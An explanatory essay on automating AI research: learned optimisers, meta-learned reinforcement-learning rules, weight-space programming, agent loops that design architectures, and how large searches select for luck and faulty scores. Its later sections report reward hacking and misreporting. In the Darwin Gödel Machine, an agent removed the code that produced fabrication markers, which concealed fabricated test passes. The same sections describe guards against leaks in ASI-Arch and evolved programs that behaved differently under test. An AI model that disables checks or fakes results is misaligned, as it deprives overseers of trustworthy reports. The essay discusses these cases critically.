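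$$\begin{aligned}c_t&=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,g_t\\ w_t&=w_{t-1}-\eta\,\big(\mathrm{sign}(c_t)+\lambda\,w_{t-1}\big)\\ m_t&=\beta_2 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t\end{aligned}$$

The defaults are $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.99$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the rule pulls every weight towards zero. Apart from that pull, each weight moves by the same amount $\eta$ at every step, whatever the size of its gradient. Lion stores one number per weight where AdamW stores two. For one image model, this cut the minimum number of chips needed from 16 to eight.

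Lion raised the accuracy of some image classifiers by up to two percentage points, and on one very large image collection it needed as little as a fifth of the computing power. But on a language dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens, models trained with Lion predicted text no better than those trained with Adafactor, a learning rule designed by hand. Lion is also unlikely to help when each training step uses fewer than 64 examples. Google still adopted it for the system that predicts clicks on its search advertisements, so a learning rule found by search was in commercial use by 2023.

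The rationale for Lion is about as good as that for many hand-written optimisers. Chen and colleagues suspect that taking the sign adds noise, which discourages a network from fitting accidents in its training data. They report that an image model trained with Lion made more errors on its training pictures than one trained with AdamW, but was about two points more accurate on new pictures. In their tests, a version with a single constant in place of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ did worse than AdamW. An earlier optimiser, signSGD, had already used the sign. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate evolutionary search that also arrived at sign-based updates. This is some evidence that the idea is sound, though the second search used training runs of only 500 steps.

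### A reinforcement-learning rule stored in a network

An agent in reinforcement learning has to work out which of its actions earned its rewards. Its learning rule therefore has to specify what the agent should predict as well as how it should learn. Most hand-written rules train a value estimate $V(s)$, a forecast of the total reward the agent will collect from situation $s$ onwards. A classic method, temporal-difference learning, corrects the forecast after each step:

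$$V(s_t)\leftarrow V(s_t)+\alpha\big[r_{t+1}+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between a better-informed forecast and the old one. The better-informed forecast is the reward just received, $r_{t+1}$, plus the forecast from the next situation, discounted by $\gamma$. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) took up what was then an open question, whether a machine could discover alternatives to concepts as basic as these.

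Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, answered it at a much larger scale. Their agent is a network that outputs a policy $\pi$, meaning a probability for each action, and two further lists of numbers, $y$ for the current situation and $z$ for each possible action. Nobody decided what $y$ and $z$ should mean. A second network, the meta-network, contains the rule. It takes in a stretch of the agent's experience, including the rewards and the agent's own outputs, and returns targets $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$. The agent's weights $\theta$ then move so as to reduce the distance $D$ between its outputs and these targets:

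$$L(\theta)=D(\hat\pi,\pi_\theta)+D(\hat y,y_\theta)+D(\hat z,z_\theta)$$

The search determined what the agent predicts and what it aims for, but people designed other parts of the system. Gradient descent still adjusts the agent's weights, and the designers kept a conventional value estimate alongside the new predictions.

The outer loop also uses gradient descent. A population of agents plays many different games, each learning by the current rule. The program calculates how a small change in the meta-network's weights $\eta$ would have changed the agents' weights, and how that would have changed their expected reward $J$:

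$$\nabla_\eta J=\Big(\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial\eta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\theta J$$

It then moves $\eta$ in the direction that raises the reward. DARTS uses a similar calculation to evaluate an architecture after one training step, but here the calculation goes back through a series of updates.

The search found the first version of the rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari video games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), Disco57 scored 13.86 on those games and beat the earlier hand-designed rules. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. Results in other environments matter more, because the search had used these same games. The rule also worked in environments that the search had not used, including ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels,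 and NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. The search for a second version, Disco103, used a wider range of environments and produced a stronger rule. This suggests that more computing power and more varied environments would yield better rules.

Oh and colleagues then found that the unlabelled predictions carry information about events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and changes in the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its probabilities over the possible actions. When they altered later predictions, the meta-network's targets for earlier moments shifted. The rule appears to build its targets from later predictions, as temporal-difference learning does, although nobody programmed it to do so.

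### Reading a program and studying a network

These findings about the discovered rule differ in kind from what people know about Lion. An engineer can work out on paper what Lion will do with any gradient. The meta-network's code specifies only the layers, and the rule itself is in the trained weights. To learn about it, researchers have to run it, record its outputs and look for patterns, just as they would with an image classifier. *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023) takes this approach to neural optimisers and examines how they behave during training. Such evidence shows what a rule has done in the environments where people watched it, but it gives much less assurance about an environment unlike any of them.

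The two forms also differ in how people can correct them. Chen and colleagues could delete the arcsine from their program and check that nothing got worse. A meta-network has no statement to delete, so an engineer who dislikes its effect on an agent must either retrain it or go back to a hand-written rule and lose whatever advantage the discovered rule had.

Chen and colleagues argued that readable rules also have a practical advantage, because simple programs are more likely to work on large models than neural optimisers, which usually learn from a few small tasks and struggle at larger scales. In reinforcement learning, Disco57's success in unfamiliar games weakens that argument. If neural rules keep improving as their training becomes more varied, developers may have to choose between the better rule and the one they can read. How much they would give up is uncertain. Goldie, Wang and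 colleagues (2025) compared ways of discovering such rules in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* and noted a severe lack of earlier comparisons.

A readable learning rule does not make the networks it trains any more readable. Weights trained with Lion are as hard to interpret as weights trained with AdamW. If the rule is itself a neural network, people have two trained networks to interpret instead of one.

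### Writing weights without a learning rule

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that a language model could change another network's weights directly, without a learning rule. They call this weight-space programming. In an older idea with a similar name, fast weight programmers, one network outputs the weights of another. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) explains that gradient descent trains the first network in a fast weight programmer, whereas in weight-space programming a general-purpose language model writes the weights itself.

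In one experiment, MIT researchers had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra modify Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 800 million weights that tended to repeat itself until it hit its length limit. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, they gave Astra a Python environment, practice problems and up to 50 rounds in which it could run the smaller model. Astra traced the repetition to a signal from two of the layers and weakened it by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The smaller model's accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of its answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33.1%.

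The edit removed an obstacle but did not teach the model any mathematics. When the team tried the same thing on Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely repeats itself, the score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. The models involved are also thousands of times smaller than Astra, as Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* points out. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved, told the newspaper that Astra probably had these abilities only because its training data included people's earlier experiments of this kind.

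An edit like this can have a better rationale than a gradient descent update because it comes with a list of changed weights and a stated purpose, but that is only useful if the language model understands the weights. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested this with a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, on image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Claude had only the numbers and could not run the networks. It correctly found that a CIFAR-10 network treats vehicles and animals as two groups. When Ahmed changed the order of the classes, Claude found the groups in their new places but was wrong about every pair of class names it interpreted, apparently because it relied on the usual order. It also described a satellite-image classifier that was 99.57% accurate as a classifier of animal photographs. The experiment shows that a model can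 give a confident but false account of weights it has partly understood, though it did not test Astra or any editing and so does not contradict the MIT results.

Other tests have had mixed results. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several models on 42 tasks. The best could write working control programs for simple tasks as raw weights, without running them, but none could reliably repair a language model or distinguish an impossible edit from a difficult one. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) had a narrower aim and more success. Its editors usually measured how a few worked examples in the prompt shift a model's internal state, then wrote that shift into the weights. On six tasks, the edited models were as accurate as models given ordinary further training on the same examples,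 but they were less robust to changes in wording.

A model can also edit itself. *Self-WSP* (2026) describes a small model that proposes changes to its own weights, and a program that keeps a change only if the altered model solves enough additional questions. The altered model then proposes the next change. A team led from the University of Illinois tried self-editing with a larger model, with 27 billion weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that under the team's second protocol, the model submitted edits in three of eight sessions and withdrew them in the other five. The best edit raised its accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Nobody had replicated the work by late November. The Illinois team recommends that a person approve every model that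 has altered itself.

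## Research loops in which language models invent architectures

ASI-Arch's language-model agents write each new architecture as a program, rather than choosing parts from a list as AgentNAS does. They then train the network, study the result and write another. A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partner institutions presented the system in July 2025 and revised its results in 2026. Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, called it "the first demonstration of Artificial Superintelligence for AI research". (This Liu is not the author of DARTS.) If that claim were right, ASI-Arch would be strong evidence that AI systems can produce architectures that are new and good enough for developers to adopt.

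### Linear attention

ASI-Arch works on a problem that many human researchers have also worked on, which is how to make attention cheaper. In ordinary attention, a language model compares each token with every earlier one. A text of $N$ tokens needs about $N^2/2$ comparisons, so doubling its length roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention replaces the growing record of earlier tokens with a memory of fixed size, a grid of numbers $S$. From each token the network computes a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$. The key is the label under which the memory stores the value, and the query is the label that the network looks up:

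$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^{\top},\qquad o_t=S_t\,q_t$$

The work per token now stays the same however long the text is, but a fixed-size memory gets crowded. If the network stores two values under the same key, a later lookup returns their sum.

DeltaNet, the human design from which ASI-Arch starts, reduces this problem by first checking what the memory already holds:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

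The bracket is the new value minus whatever the memory currently returns for that key. If the memory returns 3 and the new value is 5, the plain rule makes it return 8, while DeltaNet, with $\beta_t=1$ and a key of length one, makes it return 5. Two other human designs serve as comparisons. Gated DeltaNet also lets old contents fade, and Mamba2 comes from a different family of models with a fixed-size memory.

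### One cycle of ASI-Arch

The agents share a database that holds the code, stated motivation, test results and written analysis of every past design. The 50 designs with the highest fitness scores form a pool. At the start of each cycle, the software draws one of the top ten at random as the parent and four of the other 40 as examples.

The Researcher, the first of three agents, reads summaries of these five designs. Another language model rewords the summaries slightly every cycle to prompt different ideas. The Researcher then proposes a change to the parent, explains the motivation and writes the code. It writes the code itself because a separate programmer who saw only the description might build something else. Another model compares the motivation with the five most similar ones in the database and returns the proposal if it repeats one of them. A checker looks for mistakes in the code.

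The Engineer trains a small version of the network, with about 20 million parameters, on a billion tokens. If training crashes, the agent gets the error log and has to fix the code, so a promising idea is not discarded because of a programming error. The system also stops networks that train far more slowly than others. The Engineer tests the finished network on 500 questions from each of several standard benchmarks, and a separate language model, the judge, scores the design.

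The Analyzer compares the network's results with those of its parent and of other designs from the same parent, and tries to infer the effect of each change. The system then uses the Analyzer's description of the network's weaknesses to search a library of ideas that a language model extracted from nearly 100 papers on linear attention, with one to three ideas from each paper. It stores the analysis and the closest matches in the database, where the Researcher will find them in later cycles.

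Many such cycles run in parallel. The pool stays fixed for the first 200 designs so that the search doesn't settle too early on variations of its first successes. The software then updates the pool after every 50 designs. The prompts require each design to accept the same inputs as DeltaNet, return the same kind of output and avoid computation that grows with the square of the text's length. The Researcher can otherwise write anything, but all its designs derive from DeltaNet.

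### The fitness score, with one design worked through

The fitness score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\text{Fitness}=\tfrac13\big[\sigma(\Delta_{loss})+\sigma(\Delta_{benchmark})+\text{Judge}\big]$$

The first two parts of the score depend on how much the design improves on DeltaNet in training loss and in average benchmark score. The sigmoid $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps zero improvement to 0.5 and levels off towards 1 for large improvements, so one very large gain can't dominate the total. The judge gives a mark from 1 to 10 for qualities such as novelty, complexity and efficiency, on a scale that puts DeltaNet at 5 and Gated DeltaNet at 10.

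One of the designs, FusionGatedFIRNet, had a loss of 4.4233 at the small size, compared with 4.5749 for DeltaNet, which is an improvement of 3.3%. Its average benchmark score was 39.37 against 36.23, or 8.7% better. Liu and colleagues say that they count only differences within 10% of the baseline, but do not give the scale of the sigmoid. Assume that a 10% gain corresponds to $x=5$, and that the judge awards 8 marks, which count as 0.8. Then

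$$\text{Fitness}=\tfrac13\big[\sigma(1.66)+\sigma(4.33)+0.8\big]\approx\tfrac13\,(0.84+0.99+0.80)\approx0.88$$

DeltaNet would score 0.5. Doubling the improvement in loss would add 0.04 to the total, and one more mark from the judge would add 0.03, so the judge has a considerable effect even on this scale. If the team instead fed the raw fractions (0.033 and 0.087) into the sigmoid, the whole range from 10% worse to 10% better would count for only as much as half a mark from the judge, and differences in score would come almost entirely from the judge. The unpublished scale therefore greatly affects what ASI-Arch was searching for.

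The benchmark term is also weak because networks this small have barely begun to learn the tasks. It averages seven multiple-choice tests, three with two options, one with three and three with four, so random guessing would score about 37%. DeltaNet's 36.23% is no better than that. With 500 questions per test, sampling alone gives each average a standard error of about 0.8 points, though part of that error cancels out when networks are compared if they all get the same questions. The training loss is probably more informative at this stage.

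### From 1,773 experiments to 105 designs

ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments at the small size, which took about 10,000 GPU-hours. In 1,350 of them, the design beat DeltaNet on both loss and benchmarks. The team removed designs that were too large or complicated and trained about 400 of the rest with 340 million parameters, again on a billion tokens, which took another 10,000 GPU-hours. The 2025 version of the paper reports 106 of these designs as state of the art, and the revision reports 105.

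This second stage was necessary because small-scale scores poorly predicted how the winners would rank at a larger scale. HyenaMAFR had the best benchmark score of the group at 20 million parameters (40.69) but fell into the lower half at 340 million. The best design at 340 million, OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter, had scored an unremarkable 37.03 in its small version. All the selected designs still beat Gated DeltaNet at 340 million parameters, with lower loss and higher benchmark scores, though the team had picked them for good results at that size.

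For the final test in the 2025 version, the team trained five designs on 15 billion tokens. The best, PathGateFusionNet, averaged 48.51% over eight benchmarks, ahead of Mamba2 (47.84%), Gated DeltaNet (47.32%) and DeltaNet (46.54%). More than half of its lead over DeltaNet came from one benchmark, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. DeltaNet got 52% of these right, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing, while the other models got between 58% and 61%. Without BoolQ, the lead over DeltaNet shrinks from 1.97 points to 1.07.

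The revision moved the final test up to 1.3 billion parameters.

| | 2025 version | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Designs selected at 340 million parameters | 106 | 105 |
| Size of the final test | 340 million | 1.3 billion |
| Best design's lead over DeltaNet | 1.97 points | 0.97 points |
| Mamba2's lead over DeltaNet | 1.30 points | 0.34 points |
| Speed and memory | no comparison | slower than DeltaNet, with higher memory use |

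The lead over DeltaNet halved, but the lead over Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, barely changed, from 0.67 points in the first version to 0.63 in the second. That is a good sign because many architectural improvements disappear in larger networks. However, commercial language models are far larger than 1.3 billion parameters, and the average gain on a set of new benchmarks was only 0.29 points.

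### How much the result is worth

The slowdown shown in the last row of the table matters more here than it would for most architectures. People use linear attention because it saves time and memory, so a design that predicts text slightly better but runs more slowly loses part of that advantage. In 2025 Liu and colleagues did not compare efficiency, because they had not written the specialised low-level code that makes such networks run fast. A good engineer might recover some of the lost speed. Until someone does, a developer choosing between these designs and DeltaNet has to weigh slightly better predictions against slower running.

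The designs' larger size may explain some of their extra accuracy. By the team's count, most of the designs had between 400 and 600 million parameters, while DeltaNet's configuration has 340 million. Removing oversized designs before the second stage should have reduced this advantage, but may not have eliminated it.

The revision also reports no repeated training runs at 1.3 billion parameters, so a lead of less than one point from a single run could be partly due to luck, as it could among the image classifiers that Yang and colleagues retrained. The revision does include two shorter reruns of the search, with a different language model and 120 results each, which show that the loop can work again when restarted.

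The 2025 version also claimed "the first empirical scaling law for scientific discovery", based on a graph in which the number of state-of-the-art designs rises linearly with the GPU-hours spent. But the threshold for counting a design as state-of-the-art stayed the same throughout, so the straight line shows only that the success rate was steady, at roughly one design per 190 GPU-hours. Sampling designs from an unchanging distribution would produce the same line. The average loss and benchmark scores of the 50 designs in the pool kept improving, which is better evidence that the loop was learning, though a pool that keeps the best of a growing number of attempts would improve somewhat anyway.

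The title compares the designs to the 37th move in the second game that AlphaGo, a Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which astonished expert players. The paper's analysis of where the ideas came from suggests something more ordinary. A language model sorted the ideas in each design by their most likely source:

| Source of the idea | Selected designs | All other designs |
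|---|---|---|
| The library of human papers | 48.6% | 51.9% |
| Analysis of earlier experiments | 44.8% | 37.7% |
| Original to the model | 6.6% | 10.4% |

Only 6.6% of the ideas in the best designs were labeled original, a smaller share than in the designs that did worse. A language model assigned these labels, and they measure novelty only roughly. An idea labeled original may still come from a paper in the Researcher's training data, and an idea drawn from earlier experiments can be new to people. Still, the best designs relied mostly on familiar components such as gates and convolutions. Liu and colleagues compare this to the way human scientists build on proven technology.

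The team also argues that breakthroughs require learning from experience, and takes as proof the larger share of ideas drawn from experiments in the best designs. This evidence doesn't prove the claim, because a design from late in the search has more experiments to draw on and better parents to start from. Both its quality and the sources of its ideas could therefore reflect how late it came. The team did not test the system without the Analyzer or the library, because each run was too expensive.

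ASI-Arch is decent evidence that agents can carry out the whole cycle of architecture research with little help and find modest improvements on a recent human design. It provides little evidence on whether agents can find an architecture that people would not have reached.

### Genesys and the problem of writing valid designs

A second group independently reached similar results by a different route. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes Genesys, a system built at the Allen Institute for AI that produced 1,162 designs and trained 1,062 of them. Genesys can build on several families of human design, including the transformer, Mamba2 and RWKV6 (a recurrent model), so its designs don't all have to start from the same one.

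A proposer agent consults a library of 297 papers and suggests a change to one past design or a combination of two. A reviewer agent criticises the proposal, checks it against earlier ones and gives it a score, and the proposer revises it until the score is high enough. The language models thus act as gatekeepers, but their opinions don't enter the fitness score, which is the average performance over $M$ tasks and $K$ sizes of network:

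$$\mathcal F(B)=\frac{1}{M\cdot K}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\text{Perf}(B,\mathcal D_i,S_j)$$

Genesys tests designs on what Cheng and colleagues call a ladder of scales, training many networks at 14 million parameters and fewer at each larger size, up to 350 million.

The most useful finding is that writing and checking a program one unit at a time raised Genesys's rate of working designs by about 86 percentage points over asking a language model for the whole program. Genesys represents each design as a tree of small units, which its agents write one by one. Software checks that each unit runs, can be trained and does not look ahead in the text, and another agent assesses its quality. If a unit fails, the agents try it again and keep the finished ones.

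A simple calculation shows why the difference can be so large. Suppose a design has five units and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. The chance of getting all five right together is $0.6^5$, or about 8%. If the model instead writes one unit at a time and retries each until it is right, it needs about eight attempts at single units in total. The tree also lets engineers compare any two designs unit by unit and see exactly what the agents changed.

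The best Genesys designs beat comparison models such as GPT-2 and Mamba2 on six of nine common benchmarks, which suggests that they were competitive but not clearly superior. The largest Genesys network was only about as big as those in ASI-Arch's second stage. Both systems show that language-model agents can produce hundreds of working architectures, some of which match good human designs at small scales.

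### Loops that improve other parts of AI development

In March 2026 the group behind ASI-Arch published *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), which applies a more general system to training data and learning algorithms as well as architectures. Its architecture results don't count as a replication of ASI-Arch's because they apparently come from the same run. Both papers report 1,773 experiments, 1,350 promising candidates, 105 selected designs and a 0.97-point gain.

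The other results, on data and learning algorithms, are new. The loop evolved procedures for cleaning the text from which a language model learns. Models trained on the cleaned text scored 3.96 points higher on average, and more than 18 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The loop also searched for alternatives to GRPO, a popular rule for training language models by reinforcement learning. The evolved rules beat GRPO by up to 11.67 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and by up to 5.04 on a set of olympiad problems. These are the best cases, and because the AIME has only 30 problems a year, 11.67 points is a difference of three or four problems. The gain from better data was about four times as large as the gain from the best new architecture. Although the two gains were measured on different benchmarks, the comparison suggests that architecture may not be where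 such loops help most.

Xu and colleagues also ran some of the comparisons that ASI-Arch lacked. They found that a library of human knowledge makes the early rounds much more productive without limiting what the loop finds later. The loop's own experimental record matters more as the search goes on, and the rule for choosing which past designs to show the agent strongly affects how long the improvement lasts.

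AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, has had a more direct effect on training large models. It uses language models to modify a program, tests the result automatically and builds on the versions that score best. Xu and colleagues credit it with advances on more than 50 open mathematical problems and with improvements to data-centre scheduling and FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention. Novikov and colleagues (2025) reported in *AlphaEvolve* that the system made an important operation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster on average, cutting total training time by 1%.

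One per cent of a frontier model's training time is worth a lot of money, and here a language model helped to speed up the development of models like itself. The agent found a better way to divide large multiplications into pieces that suit the chips, but it did not change Gemini's architecture. The network computes the same thing as before, so the change does not affect how well people understand it. Engineers can also verify the change easily by comparing the outputs of the old and new programs and timing them both. Evidently, automation can improve AI development to some extent without producing unfamiliar networks.

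### An agent left to work for ten weeks

ASI-Arch and Genesys generate designs in bulk. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, instead gave one agent a single problem and observed how it worked. Over about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours, it ran roughly 100 experiments one after another. It chose each experiment, wrote the code, interpreted the result and kept a log. The agent kept changes that improved accuracy and reverted the others.

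The problem was deliberately unfamiliar. A vision transformer normally uses attention to relate different positions in a picture, but the agent had to use attention only between channels, each of which records where in the picture one kind of feature appears. It began with a weak network that classified 69.67% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and eventually reached 96.59%.

Almost 80% of that gain came from the first change the agent kept, which added a feed-forward layer to each attention block. Nearly every transformer has such a layer, so the largest single improvement came from restoring a standard part. A dozen experiments later, progress had nearly stopped. Only six of the next 29 experiments helped, by an average of 0.17 points. The agent kept adjusting settings even though this no longer worked.

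The agent then got access to research papers and explicit permission to change the network's code as well as its settings. The share of experiments that altered code rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy began to rise again. Safdar and Saadeldin take this as a sign that an agent's tools and instructions matter at least as much as its ability. But the agent was also required to start citing earlier work at the same time, so nobody can tell which of the three changes caused the improvement. The individual gains were also no larger than before.

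In the last phase, the agent tried 18 changes on ImageNet and kept two. Accuracy rose from 77.65% to 77.91%, while the number of parameters grew by a fifth. After its second success, the agent proposed five variations on the same idea, all of which failed. It kept proposing them even though it repeatedly wrote in its log that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family".

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to the keep-or-revert rule. If two changes each lower accuracy alone but would raise it together, an agent that reverts every change that lowers accuracy will never find the combination. Karpathy's autoresearch uses the same rule, so it should also tend to improve its starting design in small steps. ASI-Arch is less prone to this problem because it keeps a pool of 50 designs.

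The agent sometimes followed evidence that contradicted common practice. Ordinary vision transformers usually perform better with several parallel attention operations (called heads) than with one. The agent tested this twice for channel attention, found that a single head worked better, and gave a sensible reason. Safdar and Saadeldin still describe it as a well-read research assistant that selects and adapts published ideas, not as a source of new mechanisms. The agent also reused its training settings from CIFAR-10 on a harder dataset, where several of them hurt performance, and retuned them only after people told it to.

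This was one run of one agent on one problem, and a different model or workflow might do better. The result is still consistent with ASI-Arch's figures on originality. In both cases the agents worked competently, at a pace and volume that people would find tedious, but most of what they found was already in the literature in some form.

### Research without a score

All these loops have an advantage that much research lacks, a numerical measure of whether an attempt succeeded. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) examines how agents perform without one. In its "shadow evaluations", agents worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and each paper's original authors assessed the results. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the assessors rejected both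 of the papers they wrote. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result.

Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may judge someone else's answer harshly. But the failures are informative because engineering was not the obstacle. An agent that can build and run every experiment still has to decide which experiments would answer the question and what their results mean. In ASI-Arch, people made most of those decisions before the first cycle, when they chose linear attention as the problem, DeltaNet as the starting point and the fitness score as the measure of success.

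## What a search selects for without being asked

In ASI-Arch, as in the earlier searches, people choose a fitness score and the program keeps whatever raises it. The score is a stand-in for what people want. It rests on a limited number of test questions, it leaves out most of a network's properties, and the software that calculates it may have faults. These shortcomings matter little when a researcher compares two designs, but a program that compares thousands is likely to pick one that benefited from them.

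### The luckiest of a thousand

Suppose a search compares networks whose true accuracy, meaning their accuracy over an unlimited supply of questions, averages 70% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The test has about 130 questions, so luck adds an independent error to each score, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The scores therefore have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ points. If everything follows the bell curve, the average true accuracy of the networks with a given score is

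$$E[\text{true}\mid\text{score}]=70+\frac{3^2}{3^2+4^2}\,(\text{score}-70)$$

Only 9/25 of a network's lead over the average, or 36%, is real. The highest score rises with the number of candidates, and the part of it that comes from luck rises too:

| Candidates tested | Winner's average score | Winner's average true accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 |
| 10 | 77.7% | 72.8% | 4.9 |
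| 100 | 82.5% | 74.5% | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 86.2% | 75.8% | 10.4 |

The search still helps, since the winner is better than an average candidate. But going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises the winner's score by 3.7 points and its true accuracy by only 1.3.

Retesting the winner on new questions shows the gap, because its average score on them is 75.8%. Retesting corrects the estimate but doesn't find a better network. Selecting with a longer test improves both the estimate and the choice of network. With 16 times as many questions, the error shrinks to 1 point, and the top scorer among 1,000 candidates gets about 80%, with a true accuracy of about 79%.

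### A coding agent that rewrites itself

A real search shows a gap of this kind, along with a more serious fault. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system that improves a coding agent by letting it rewrite its own Python code. The language model inside the agent stays the same, so the system changes the agent's tools and working methods but not a network's architecture. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would modify itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests:

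1. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The program tries the new agent on ten coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, on about 50 more.
4. Every working agent goes into the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent, because a later agent may build on it.

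After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of software problems, up from 20.0% at the start. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves a tool that replaces one passage of a file instead of the whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best.

On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7% of the full set. The starting agent, which no search had selected, scored about the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%). This matches the pattern in the worked example, but a single drop of 7.3 points is weak evidence because a score on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 points.

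Much of the improvement was real. The best agent from the SWE-bench search solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, which that search had never used. Running on a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same agent solved 59.5% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, with the best Polyglot agent solving 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%.

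### Winning by breaking the score

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on a different problem. The language model sometimes writes text that looks like a test run when its input gets very long, including a report that every test passed, without having run anything. To detect this, the agent's code inserted a marker in the record whenever the agent used a tool. The scoring program counted it as a fabrication if the markers appeared in text the model wrote itself.

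The highest possible score was 2. One agent reached 1.67 by legitimate means, such as deleting fabricated results from the model's output. Another reached 2.0 after only two changes. It had been told to leave alone the markers that the scoring program looked for, but it removed the code that wrote them, so the program detected nothing even though the fabrications continued.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring program from the agents, and they report that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the agents could see the program. Hiding it was not enough because the score depended on evidence that the agents' own code produced. A comment in the altered code describes the change as a move to a more structured format, so it may have begun as ordinary tidying. The search would have rewarded the change whether or not it was meant to raise the score. A system can game a score in this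 way without having acquired an objective of its own.

Larger searches are also more likely to find such faults. If one candidate in 1,000 breaks the score, a search with ten candidates has a 1% chance of including one, and a search with 1,000 has a 63% chance. New test questions don't help, because an agent that disables the detector gets a perfect score on those too. Someone has to read the change or check the behaviour by a separate method. Here the change was easy to spot because it was a few lines of Python.

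People who work with evolutionary search have known about the problem for decades. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues collected examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for speed, hoping for new ways to walk or crawl, and got tall, rigid bodies that gained speed by falling over. In another, Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed the faster ones. The programs evolved to stop copying themselves during the test, so he did not remove them.

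A score can also mislead without any fault in the software. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses skill at coding tasks as a measure of an agent's ability to improve itself, which is plausible but still an assumption. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), instead measures the productivity of a whole clade (an agent and its descendants).

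### The guards in ASI-Arch

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the revised account of ASI-Arch, describes the system's chain of training and benchmarks as "vulnerable to reward hacking". Reward hacking means raising a score without doing the intended task.

The main danger in a search for language model architectures is an information leak. A language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. If a mistake in the code lets information from later tokens reach earlier positions, the network can copy the token it is supposed to predict. Its training loss then falls sharply, and the search scores the faulty design as excellent.

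One guard discards any design whose training loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's. At the small size, DeltaNet's loss was 4.57, so the cut-off is about 4.12, which corresponds to a fall in perplexity from about 97 to 61. The rule is sensible because real improvements are usually much smaller. The largest among the selected designs was about 6%. But the rule would also discard a real breakthrough, which is what the system was built to find. It also misses small leaks. A bug that lowers the loss by 5% would pass, and the design could then become a parent of later ones.

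The second guard tests for the leak directly by changing the later tokens of a text and checking that the network's internal values at earlier positions stay the same. This catches a leaking network even if its advantage is small, without rejecting a genuine breakthrough. ASI-Arch runs this check only when it retrains promising designs with 340 million parameters. At the smaller size, it relies on its code checker to catch leaks. Running the check on every design that crosses the 10% line, instead of discarding those designs, would remove most of the conflict between guarding against bugs and staying open to surprising results.

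### Properties that nobody scored

A search can also change a property that its score ignores. Suppose robustness has a correlation of −0.3 with the score. The best of 1,000 candidates will be, on average, about one standard deviation less robust than a typical candidate.

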